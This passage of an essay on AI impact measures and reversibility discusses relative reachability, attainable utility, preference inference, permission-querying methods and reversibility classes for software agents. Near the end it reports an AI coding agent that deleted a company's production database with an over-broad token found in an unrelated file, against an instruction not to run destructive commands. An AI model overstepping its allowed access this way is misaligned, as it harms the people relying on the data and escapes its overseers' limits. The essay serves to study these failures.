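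The comparison also doesn't give a neutral way to choose a description. A physicist can decide between Alice's description and Bob's by checking what equipment each has. The widow in Armstrong's example has no equipment for sorting water molecules, but she still cares which water is in the bucket.

Some limits hold under every coarse-graining. For example, no process that can be repeated indefinitely can extract energy from a single large body at a constant temperature. Such limits can help an agent work out how much energy a reversal needs. But refilling the bucket from the pool takes the same energy whether the bucket first held ordinary water or the husband's bath water.

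### Weighting the penalty

Krakovna replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that a penalty can treat the buckets differently in two ways. First, the designer can adjust β, the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward. If the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, a low β lets it kick the bucket. Armstrong agreed.

However, β reflects the importance of the task, not what is in the bucket. Suppose running straight through the pool gains the robot 0.02 and the measure gives a penalty of 0.5β for kicking any of the three buckets. The robot then kicks them all if β is below 0.04 and spares them all if it is above, so no value of β makes it kick the ordinary bucket but spare the bath water.

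Krakovna's other suggestion was to give some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed this for relative reachability, where it gives

d = Σ wₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The weight wₓ replaces the equal weight 1/|S| for each state x. A large weight on states in which the bucket still holds the original bath water would protect that water, while the weight for ordinary water could be near zero. This works only if the state description distinguishes the original water from a refill. The weights are also information about what people value, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback.

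Krakovna didn't mind this dependence on values, as long as the measure needed less information about them than learning human preferences in general would. Armstrong replied that in that case they fully agreed. He had argued only that an agent needs some human preferences, not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested attainable utility might rank the buckets correctly without any such information. Kicking over a useful mixture of salts makes any goal that needs the mixture harder to pursue, by roughly the cost of replacing it. An expensive mixture would therefore get more protection than a cheap one. Cohen was very unsure whether the method would work this way in practice. Even if it did, it would help with the industrial water but not the bath water, which nobody can make again and hardly any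 goals depend on.

### Power instead of states

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, replied that his method is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. He said it has little to do with literal reversibility. He added that the robot would walk round the bucket anyway, because kicking it would affect most of the auxiliary goals, and that walking round it carries no real risk.

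Turner developed this view five weeks later in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), which he posted as TurnTrout. He argues that an event's impact depends on how much it matters to someone, not on how much it changes the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone. A $20,000 bonus matters a great deal, even to someone who doesn't know what things are made of.

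Armstrong answered that the robot can't always walk around the bucket. When it has to do something like kicking it, the robot needs to know whether the contents matter. Random auxiliary goals may or may not include one that depends on the salts or the exact molecules, so the robot could protect water nobody needs, or spill water it should have left alone.

Turner thought a realistic version could avoid questions about molecules by defining its goals over what the agent's sensors detect. But then the state description depends on the choice of sensors. A camera can't detect dissolved salt, so if the robot refilled the bucket from the pool, goals defined over camera images would show no loss. Adding a salinity sensor could change the result, but someone would first have to think salt mattered enough to install one.

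Krakovna wrote in another comment that, without information about human preferences, nothing guarantees that a measure will use a description that distinguishes a valuable bucket from a worthless one. Turner called her summary very cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what such a measure needs to do. A condition in his later post supports her point, because it requires a description of the world to be detailed enough to represent what a person cares about.

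The seriousness of the bucket problem therefore depends on what the measure is for. Spilling the bath water is a tolerable mistake if the aim is only to prevent an agent from taking control, but a careful household robot is supposed to avoid just that kind of mistake. Turner says he kept vase examples out of the early posts in his series because he thinks they encourage the wrong way of looking at the problem.

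### Large later consequences

Donald Hobson, another commenter, tried to find a test that doesn't refer to people. He suggested that the robot should look for large differences in what happens later, even if the bucket looks the same after a refill. The industrial water differs only slightly from pool water, but replacing it could make a machine fail. In his extreme version, the wrong balance of salts makes a nuclear reactor explode.

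Hobson defined a large difference using quantities that help predict the future. The total mass of sand in a box stays useful for a long time, whereas a number computed from the exact position of one atom soon becomes useless. The robot would have an hour to act and another hour to reverse the action. It would then compare these quantities with what they would have been if it had done nothing. He also suggested a simpler rule, that the robot shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It could shuffle a pack of cards, but it couldn't move its elbow if it knew this would cause a hurricane.

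Armstrong objected that people's standard for an acceptable substitute doesn't match a physical one. They would accept purple alcohol instead of water if they needed only a liquid, but would accept no substitute if they wanted the husband's bath water. He asked whether Hobson was leaving it to people to decide which effects were significant, and Hobson said he was not.

Hobson's test works well for the reactor, but the bath water is a harder case. If the widow discovers the loss, her grief is a later consequence, but it involves so little energy that a test sensitive enough to detect it would also detect countless trivial reactions. If the robot refills the bucket without anyone noticing, there may be no later difference to detect, although many people would still say she had lost something. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing like it worked.

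### Learning from how people have left a room

An agent that needs some information about preferences may be able to get it with little effort. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have usually been using a room before a robot arrives. If a vase in a busy room is still whole, they were probably taking care not to break it.

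Suppose a woman who doesn't care about a vase has an even chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, while one who cares never breaks it. The vase would survive three crossings with probability 0.125 if she didn't care and 1 if she did. If a robot first thought she was equally likely to care or not, and the vase is still whole after three crossings, it should now put the probability that she cares at 1 / 1.125, or about 0.89.

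Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to many features at once:

1. The designer describes each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, receives a reward θ · f(s), where θ is an unknown weight for each feature.
2. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, usually choosing actions that were better for her but sometimes making mistakes.
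3. For a given θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led to the present state s₀. The total is p(s₀ | θ).
4. It adjusts θ to make s₀ more probable, and repeats the calculation until it finds the best weights.

The robot then acts on the sum of Alice's inferred reward and the task reward, with a number λ setting their relative weight. In the main test, its task was to reach a purple door, and the task reward did not account for the vase in its way. RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. RLSP also inferred a slight liking for carpets, but only because most of the routes Alice could have taken crossed one.

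The table compares RLSP with relative reachability and with a simple penalty for any change in the features.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Avoid a moving toy train | broke the train | succeeded | succeeded |
| Pick apples without being told to | failed | failed | succeeded |
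| Put a battery in the train when the task rewards it | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeded |
| Put a battery in the train when the task doesn't mention it | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | succeeded | succeeded | broke the vase |

The battery test shows what information about preferences can add. Nobody replaces used batteries in the test environment, so putting one in the train is irreversible, and both penalties discourage it. RLSP started from a state in which the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot used the other battery.

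RLSP failed to protect the last vase only when it knew where Alice had started. From there, she would never have gone near the vase, whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. When the algorithm considered every possible starting point, some of her routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The same reasoning could help in the Turf test world, where an agent with a reversibility estimator keeps off the grass even if the owner wants a worn track. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no footprints, the robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off and that it should too. The inference would be weaker if someone had laid the carpet that morning.

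Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot already knows how the world works and that a designer has chosen the features. They also note that RLSP would not infer preferences for things people value but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. And the robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

Krakovna and colleagues also criticise the reliance on features. They expect the method to cause interference where things change by themselves, because it treats the starting state as the one people want. The robot let the toy train keep moving, which partly answers this second objection. But a moving train isn't lost the way eaten sushi is, so the result doesn't rule out interference in cases like the sushi.

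*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm that learns its own features instead of relying on hand-chosen ones, and learns to simulate human actions backwards in time. In simulated physical environments, it could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it perfectly. The approach can therefore work beyond small grids, though copying a skill is a different test from avoiding side effects such as breaking a vase.

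This approach might even protect the bath water, but only if the robot's features include how long the same water has been there. People normally let bath water drain away, so a bucket of it that has stood untouched for a year suggests that somebody is keeping it.

### Asking about selected features

The robot could also ask the widow, but a house contains thousands of things a robot might change, and nobody wants to answer a question about each one. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents a way to choose a few useful questions.

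One approach divides features into those the robot may change (*free*), those it must not change (*locked*), and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot treats unknown features as locked until someone tells it otherwise. This is stricter than avoiding irreversible actions, because the robot won't open a door without permission even if it could close it again.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with three doors, three boxes and a carpet. To find out which features are worth asking about, it first plans as if it could change all of them. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again with the carpet locked and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door. It repeats this with different features locked and finds that only the carpet, two of the boxes and one door could affect its choice, so it never needs to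 ask about the other three features.

If the robot can ask only a limited number of questions, it chooses the set with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose, over all possible answers, by asking those questions instead of another set of the same size. Suppose a known safe route takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 2, and a route that requires both moving a box and opening a door takes 5. With one question, the robot should ask about the carpet. If it asked about the door instead, it could miss the chance to save 8 minutes, and permission to open the door wouldn't help unless it could also move the box.

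Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 randomly generated grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. The method always found the best set of questions, and it was much faster than checking every possible set. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few.

Reversibility can also help the robot decide what to ask. In an extension of the method, some features are *revertible*, which means the robot may change them if it changes them back by the end. With the simpler method, the robot asked whether it could open the door and whether it could leave it open. With the better method, it asked whether it could open the door and whether it could walk on the carpet. Permission to leave the door open was worth little because closing it takes only one extra step.

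The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows at least one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers cases where it doesn't, and has the robot ask questions until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two possible routes. Both go through a closed door, but one also requires moving a box and the other dirties a carpet. The robot estimates a 0.5 chance of permission for the door and a 0.6 chance each for the box and the carpet. If it asks about the door first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. If it starts with the box or the carpet because permission seems more likely, it needs 2.24.

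The 2020 paper assumes that the robot already has a list of features and that the person understands them. The wording of a question about the bucket would matter. The widow might agree if the robot asked to move some water, but refuse if it asked to replace the water in that bucket.

A language model could generate features for the list, just as Heitzig and Potham propose using one to list people's possible goals. Based on what people have written about keepsakes, it could include an object's history as well as its condition. The list still wouldn't show that this bucket held a dead man's bath water, but the robot would have a reason to ask before kicking it.

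## Harms that can be undone and good changes that cannot

A robot has reason to ask before emptying the widow's bucket because the loss would be both permanent and unwelcome. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

| | Harmful | Welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | locking someone in a room for an hour; cutting off a hospital's power | moving a chair to where its owner wants it; lending a neighbour a ladder |
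| Cannot be undone | breaking an heirloom; wiping out a species | curing an infection; eradicating smallpox; paying a debt; keeping a promise |

A veto on irreversible actions gives the right answer for the chair and the heirloom. But it lets the robot lock someone in a room and stops it from curing an infection.

Kruusmaa and colleagues conjectured that the most undesirable actions are typically irreversible. Even if they are right, most irreversible actions may be harmless. Suppose a household robot considers 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do serious harm, and 18 of those 20 are irreversible. A veto on irreversible actions would stop nine-tenths of the seriously harmful ones. But suppose another 182 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible and harmless or useful, such as posting a letter or cooking a meal. The veto would block these too, so only 9 per cent of the 200 actions it blocked would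 have done serious harm.

### Harms that leave no trace

The degree of reversibility measures whether an agent can return to an earlier state, not what happens on the way. If a robot burns someone's hand and the skin heals completely, the final state contains no record of the pain. Sunstein calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if whatever people can do is not enough. A robot that takes money from an account can put it back, but that may not be enough if the owner missed a rent payment in the meantime.

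Permanence makes a harm worse, but only by a limited factor if later harm counts for less. In the earlier example, a harm of 1 unit a day adds up to 6.8 over a week and to 100 if it never ends, which is about 15 times as much. A harm of 20 units a day that ends after a week adds up to about 136. A week of severe pain can therefore be worse than a permanent scratch on a wall.

Whether cutting a hospital's power causes irreversible harm can depend on its backup supply. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* reports 97 failures of the outside supply at one hospital between March 2020 and November 2021, most of them very short. Once, the hospital's generator also failed and a building had no power for over an hour and a half, but intensive care continued with backup devices and extra batteries. According to *When disasters strike the emergency department*, losing power is a disaster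 only when the auxiliary supply also fails, and patients have died in such failures. An agent can turn the power back on just as easily whether or not the backup works, so being able to restore it easily doesn't show that cutting it is safe.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was a much larger test. The power was off for about ten hours, and the Spanish grid had fully recovered by eleven the next morning. Officials reported eight deaths, four of them linked to substitutes for mains electricity, such as generators and candles. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared total deaths with the number expected without a blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths (95 per cent interval 28 to 300) in Spain over that day and the next two, an increase of 2.4 per cent. Most were among women aged 85 and over.

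The study found no clear excess of deaths on the day of the blackout, in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but an agent that cut the power and later checked only the grid would have found everything restored. Including every resident in the state description would make the deaths count as irreversible, but the agent would still have to predict a small rise in deaths that appeared a day or two later.

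### Counting lost time and suffering as irreversible

A supporter of the rule could reply that these harms are irreversible because nobody can give the prisoner back the lost hour or make it true that the burn never hurt.

But by that standard, as Sunstein objected, every action is irreversible, and so is doing nothing. A veto on irreversible choices would block every option. A penalty would subtract the same amount from each option, leaving their ranking unchanged, so the robot in the vase room would still break the vase.

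*Precautions & nature* makes a related objection to the strongest forms of the precautionary principle, which call for action against unproven risks. Regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

The designer could include only part of the past in the state. A running total of minutes of pain never goes down, so including it makes hurting someone irreversible but not crossing a room. A robot that avoids irreversible actions would then avoid burning people. But a running total of minutes of laughter never goes down either, and a robot that tracked it would avoid telling jokes. To include pain and leave out laughter, the designer has to know which of them is bad.

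Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he asks whether the word only describes a change or also evaluates it. Someone who calls an hour of pain irreversible but does not say the same of an hour of laughter is using the word to evaluate.

### Good changes that nobody can undo

People usually want a cure for an infection to be permanent. An agent that is penalized for irreversible changes will still make one that its task requires if the reward outweighs the penalty. For example, a medical robot that earns 1 point for a cure and loses 0.5 for making a permanent change will still cure the patient, just as a cooking robot will still break eggs to make a meal.

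If a good change isn't part of the task, the agent gets no reward for it to offset the penalty on impact. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing other work. They say it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Similarly, a household robot that could pay an overdue bill would leave it unpaid, because the payment couldn't be undone and nobody had told the robot to make it.

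A penalty can also lead an agent to leave a welcome task unfinished. Suppose a village has ten people and a disease that they can catch more than once. The state records who is ill, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. As long as one person is infected, the agent could let the disease spread again, so all the states remain reachable. Once everybody is healthy, the disease is gone and the other 1,023 states are out of reach. Relative reachability is then 0.999 without discounting, compared with 0.5 for breaking the only vase in a room.

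If the robot earns 0.1 for each cure, it cures nine villagers without penalty. Curing the tenth would gain it 0.1 and lose it 0.999β, so for any β above about 0.1 it leaves the last person ill. It could also cure everybody and keep a live sample of the disease. Two laboratories have kept the smallpox virus since the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but they keep it for research, not in case anybody wants the disease back. To cure the last villager, the robot needs to know that nobody wants to preserve the states in which people are ill. The weights on states proposed by Krakovna and colleagues could provide this information if people gave those states a weight of zero.

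Measuring people's options instead of the agent's would also help with the cure, because a healthy person can achieve more goals. It works less well for repaying a debt, which leaves the debtor able to do less and the creditor able to do more. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power, so it could count the repayment as a loss if the creditor was already the more powerful of the two.

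Keeping a promise and breaking it are both irreversible. If an assistant has promised to deliver a form by Friday, by Saturday it will have either kept or broken that promise, and it can't change which. Forbidding both outcomes would leave the assistant no acceptable choice. Penalizing both equally would give it no reason to prefer one, so it needs some other reason to keep its word.

### When waiting does the harm

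An agent can also allow permanent harm by waiting. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of survival if a medical robot gives a drug immediately, and the chance falls by 0.05 for every hour of delay. The patient also has a 0.05 chance of being allergic to the drug, and an allergic reaction would be fatal. A doctor could check for the allergy and, if necessary, choose an equally effective drug.

If the robot gives the drug straight away, the patient's chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If it waits t hours for the doctor, the chance is 0.9 − 0.05t. Waiting is better only if the doctor answers within 54 minutes. After six hours, the chance is 0.6.

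The robot can't remove the drug once the patient has absorbed it, so a veto on irreversible actions would stop the robot from giving it, however long the doctor took. If irreversible actions were instead penalized using the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing, the robot would lose reward for treating the patient but not for letting the patient die.

The designer could instead judge waiting like any other action. If the patient's decline is permanent, waiting would be irreversible too, and a veto would block every option. A usable veto therefore needs an exception for inaction.

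### Causing harm and allowing it

This exception resembles the common moral view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The exception might be defensible if that view is correct and an agent can tell doing from allowing without knowing what people value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes disagreements about both points.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act. He thought people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so harming them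 requires a stronger reason than failing to help them, even if an unjustified killing is as bad as an unjustified failure to save someone.

On Quinn's view, the robot needs a stronger reason to give a dangerous drug than to withhold it, but it still needs a reason to withhold it. The encyclopedia's entry gives parents who fail to feed their children as a morally appalling case of letting someone die. A robot responsible for a patient is more like a parent than a passer-by, so the exception for inaction has to depend on the agent's role.

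#### Telling them apart

Alan Donagan proposed that a person allows a harm, rather than does it, if the harm would have occurred without their intervention. An agent with an inaction baseline makes almost the same comparison, and both have trouble when somebody else is ready to do the harm. In an example from Howard-Snyder, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death, but a colleague would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home. A test of this kind implies that Franz only allowed the death. An agent with an inaction baseline could likewise delete someone's files without a penalty if another program was about to delete them.

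Jonathan Bennett suggested that a person allows a harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have led to it. Quinn objected with the case of Henry, who is in a room where any movement will set off a bomb and kill Bill. Almost everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so Bennett's test implies that if Henry waves his arm, he merely allows Bill to die. For a robot, the test's result would also depend on how finely the designer had divided its movements into separate actions.

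Removing a protection is even harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. If a firefighter puts a net under someone jumping from a burning building and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to have killed the jumper. But a doctor who takes a patient off a respirator to save five others seems to have allowed a death. On Jeff McMahan's account, removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and the protection either needs that person's continued help or isn't yet working. On this account, a robot deciding whether unplugging a cable would do harm or allow it would need to know who supplied the power, as well as what the cable does.

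According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Cushman and colleagues suggest that whether people approve of an act influences whether they class it as doing or allowing. An agent that learned the distinction from people's descriptions would probably learn some of their values too.

#### Harm from the agent's own earlier actions

Jason Hanna discusses someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. If the poisoner can either warn the victim or save five other people from drowning, Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn the victim. Normally saving five people is better than saving one, so failing to stop the effects of one's own act seems worse than merely allowing a harm.

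With a stepwise baseline, an agent would be penalized when it poisoned the tea but would have no reason to warn anyone afterward. The earlier example of the open front door has the same problem.

#### An argument for doing almost nothing

Treating inaction as the safe choice can also lead to the absurd conclusion that people should move as little as possible. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions. Even a short car journey may change who meets whom, and so contribute to harms and benefits far in the future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, but doing good has no matching advantage over allowing it. This asymmetry counts against acting even if the expected harms and benefits are equal.

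Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem for artificial agents. In an environment where small disturbances have large effects, almost any action leads to a very different future than doing nothing would. An agent penalized for that difference does nothing unless the penalty is so small that it may no longer prevent real damage.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. Charlotte Unruh instead argues that doing harm is harder to justify only if it raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to the shops, for example, doesn't make any particular future person more likely to suffer, as far as the driver can tell. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar technical idea from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. An agent would compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without its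 action, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two exact futures. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that used this idea.

These replies could stop the agent from freezing, but they don't make inaction safe for the patient, whose risk rises every hour. The distinction between doing and allowing justifies some extra caution about acting, but not a rule that ignores what happens while the agent waits.

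### Losses made of small steps

Steps that people could each have undone can add up to a loss that is hard to undo. Suppose an assistant takes over a person's bookkeeping, and the person can take it back at any time. If the person's unused skill declines by 2 per cent a week, about 12 per cent of it will be left after two years (0.98¹⁰⁴), although a weekly check would show only a 2 per cent loss each time. The person could in principle learn bookkeeping again, but by then there may be nobody with the time to teach it and no records that a beginner could follow.

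Someone who lets a robot choose dinner can choose for themselves the next day, but after several years of this habit they may no longer think of choosing.

Crowding out can involve many agents. A village shop might serve 300 households and need 200 to stay open. Each household has its own assistant, and one by one the assistants start ordering groceries from a warehouse. After the first 100 households leave, any of them can still go back. When the next one leaves, the shop closes. That household's assistant did the same thing as the others, and it can't tell that its order is the irreversible one unless it knows how many customers remain.

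In the earlier example, the combined chance of reversing the ten risky steps could be calculated from the chance for each step. Here, each step changes the conditions that made the previous ones reversible. An agent could look for such losses by comparing the present with a year ago instead of with the previous step. But it would have to separate its own effects from everybody else's, or it might interfere with changes that people had chosen. It would also detect a child gradually learning to read, which is just as hard to undo but is something most parents want.

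### Where the premises hold

The first premise in the argument for avoiding irreversible actions was that most serious mistakes cannot be undone. This is reasonable where most of what people could lose is durable and hard to replace, as in an archive or a room full of antiques. It is much less reliable where an agent can hurt, frighten or confine people, or interrupt a service they depend on. It is false as a general claim, because a short period of intense suffering can be worse than a small permanent loss.

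The second premise, that people will notice a reversible mistake and correct it easily, depends on how quickly the harm builds up. It holds if somebody is watching, can see the effect, and can reverse it before it spreads. Backup supplies give people more time, as the batteries did in intensive care. In the Spanish blackout, everybody noticed the failure at once and engineers restored the grid within a day, but that was probably too slow for some of the people who died. When losses are gradual, there may be no single mistake to notice.

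The fourth premise, that the world stays acceptable if the agent holds back, is true in a warehouse at night, where nothing will spoil before a person can take over in the morning. It is false on a hospital ward if only the agent can help in time. In other cases, whether it is true depends on how fast things get worse, how soon somebody else can act, and what the agent is responsible for.

All three premises are plausible in many of the small test worlds, because these worlds contain boxes and vases but nobody who can feel pain, and nothing gets worse while the agent waits. Good results there support avoiding irreversible actions in similar settings, but provide little evidence that the approach would work in a hospital or a family home.

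## Reversibility checks for AI agents that act through software

Agents in the small test worlds had no information about people except what someone gave them. By 2026, many agents ran on large language models, which learn much of what people value from huge amounts of text. These agents send messages, edit files and place orders, and they don't need a reversibility estimator to tell that people would rather lose a temporary file than a thesis. Designers are less sure whether an agent will use this information when it acts, and whether it has the right facts about what an action will do.

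*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether language models already take reversibility into account. In each of 156 short scenarios, ten models chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Twelve pairs of scenarios tested reversibility. In one pair, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files, and the action is either moving an image to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, or deleting it permanently. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because some pairs also differed in other ways, such as whether the task could succeed.

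Whether the user had asked for the action had a larger effect. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the models took it 78.3 to 100 percentage points less often. An agent can therefore have two separate reasons to stop, and both applied in one of the best-documented accidents of 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting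 company Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But the token also allowed every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes, and Crane writes that nothing had warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token had the widest access possible and that Railway's design made narrower tokens easy to miss.

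When customers deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, during which they could cancel. The agent instead sent its request directly to Railway's servers, which ran such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

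*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage over a weekend. Car rental businesses lost access to their customer records and bookings. Deleting the volume also made the backups look unavailable. Railway's first replies suggested that it could not recover anything, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). But by 27 April, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

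Whether the deletion was reversible therefore depended on who was trying to reverse it. Neither the agent nor Crane could undo it, but Railway's staff could. As with the Spanish blackout, restoring the system did not undo the disruption that had already happened.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated one describing the deletion of a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one shows that the model could classify the action correctly when asked. The agent also had a written instruction not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user requested them. The instruction referred to Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting a volume went against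 the instruction's purpose more than its wording.

Railway responded by making deletions reversible, delaying each one for 48 hours however it is requested. Abdelwahab says the aim is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Weld and Etzioni observed in 1994 that most actions are reversible partly because people have arranged their surroundings that way, and Railway's change is a recent example. The delay protects customers from a careless agent but does not make the agent more careful.

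An undo command can't prevent every loss, because undoing can itself go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

When an action through software goes wrong, people can sometimes restore the earlier state, as Railway did. Otherwise they may be able to compensate for it, for example by cancelling a booking and paying a fee. Database researchers developed compensation in the 1980s for long transactions called sagas. If a saga fails partway, the program runs a compensating action for each step it has already completed. Neither remedy works for some effects, such as a stranger learning the contents of a confidential file that an agent sent them, even if the message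 is later deleted.

Researchers classify some ordinary actions differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a sent email as an example of an action an agent can compensate for by sending a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Each classification fits some emails. If the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction repairs nearly all the damage, but if it revealed a patient's diagnosis, a correction is useless. An agent sends both emails the same way, so it has to read the email and know why people keep diagnoses private.

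### Five classes and three requirements

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of reversibility, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes, as when the agent reads a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
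| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords or the availability of a service also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction and anything else that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or the user it works for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first requirement but neither of the others.

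The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the data. It belonged in R3 at best, and R4 would have been the sensible label before anyone knew that recovery was possible. The new 48-hour window lets customers restore a volume themselves, but a deletion still belongs in R3 if it takes a service offline in the meantime, because that class includes changes to availability. The scheme is stricter here than the degree of reversibility, which would be 1 for any deletion the agent could cancel with certainty.

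A program assigns the classes using fixed rules, without a language model. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class, and any call the program doesn't recognise counts as R4. The class can depend on the details of a call, because the same database tool may read records in one call and erase them in another. A designer can move an action to R1 by having the system save the current state first. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class. A saved copy of a private file does not count as protection against a payment or disclosure made by the same call.

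Such a program works best when an agent uses a fixed list of tools. The PocketOS agent instead typed a general-purpose command that can send almost any request to almost any server. A classifier would have to either understand each such command or treat them all as R4 and constantly stop the agent. Waghmare and Sufi say their tests do not show that the program can classify arbitrary code.

### Disagreement about the labels

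Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change something. The labels are drafts written with help from AI, and they describe the most each tool can do rather than how people normally use it.

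The protocol lets toolmakers annotate their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their own classes and compared them with the registry. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had annotations that differed from the registry. In 20 cases the annotations would have let an agent act where the registry required approval, and in 41 they would have required approval where the registry did not. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry were annotated as read-only. The annotations also cannot express compensation, so they could not match any of the R2 labels.

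There was more disagreement when Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools. Of the 148 that Sufi rated, 75 matched the registry, 67 got a less reversible class, and 6 got a more reversible one. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi put only 2 tools in that class. The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

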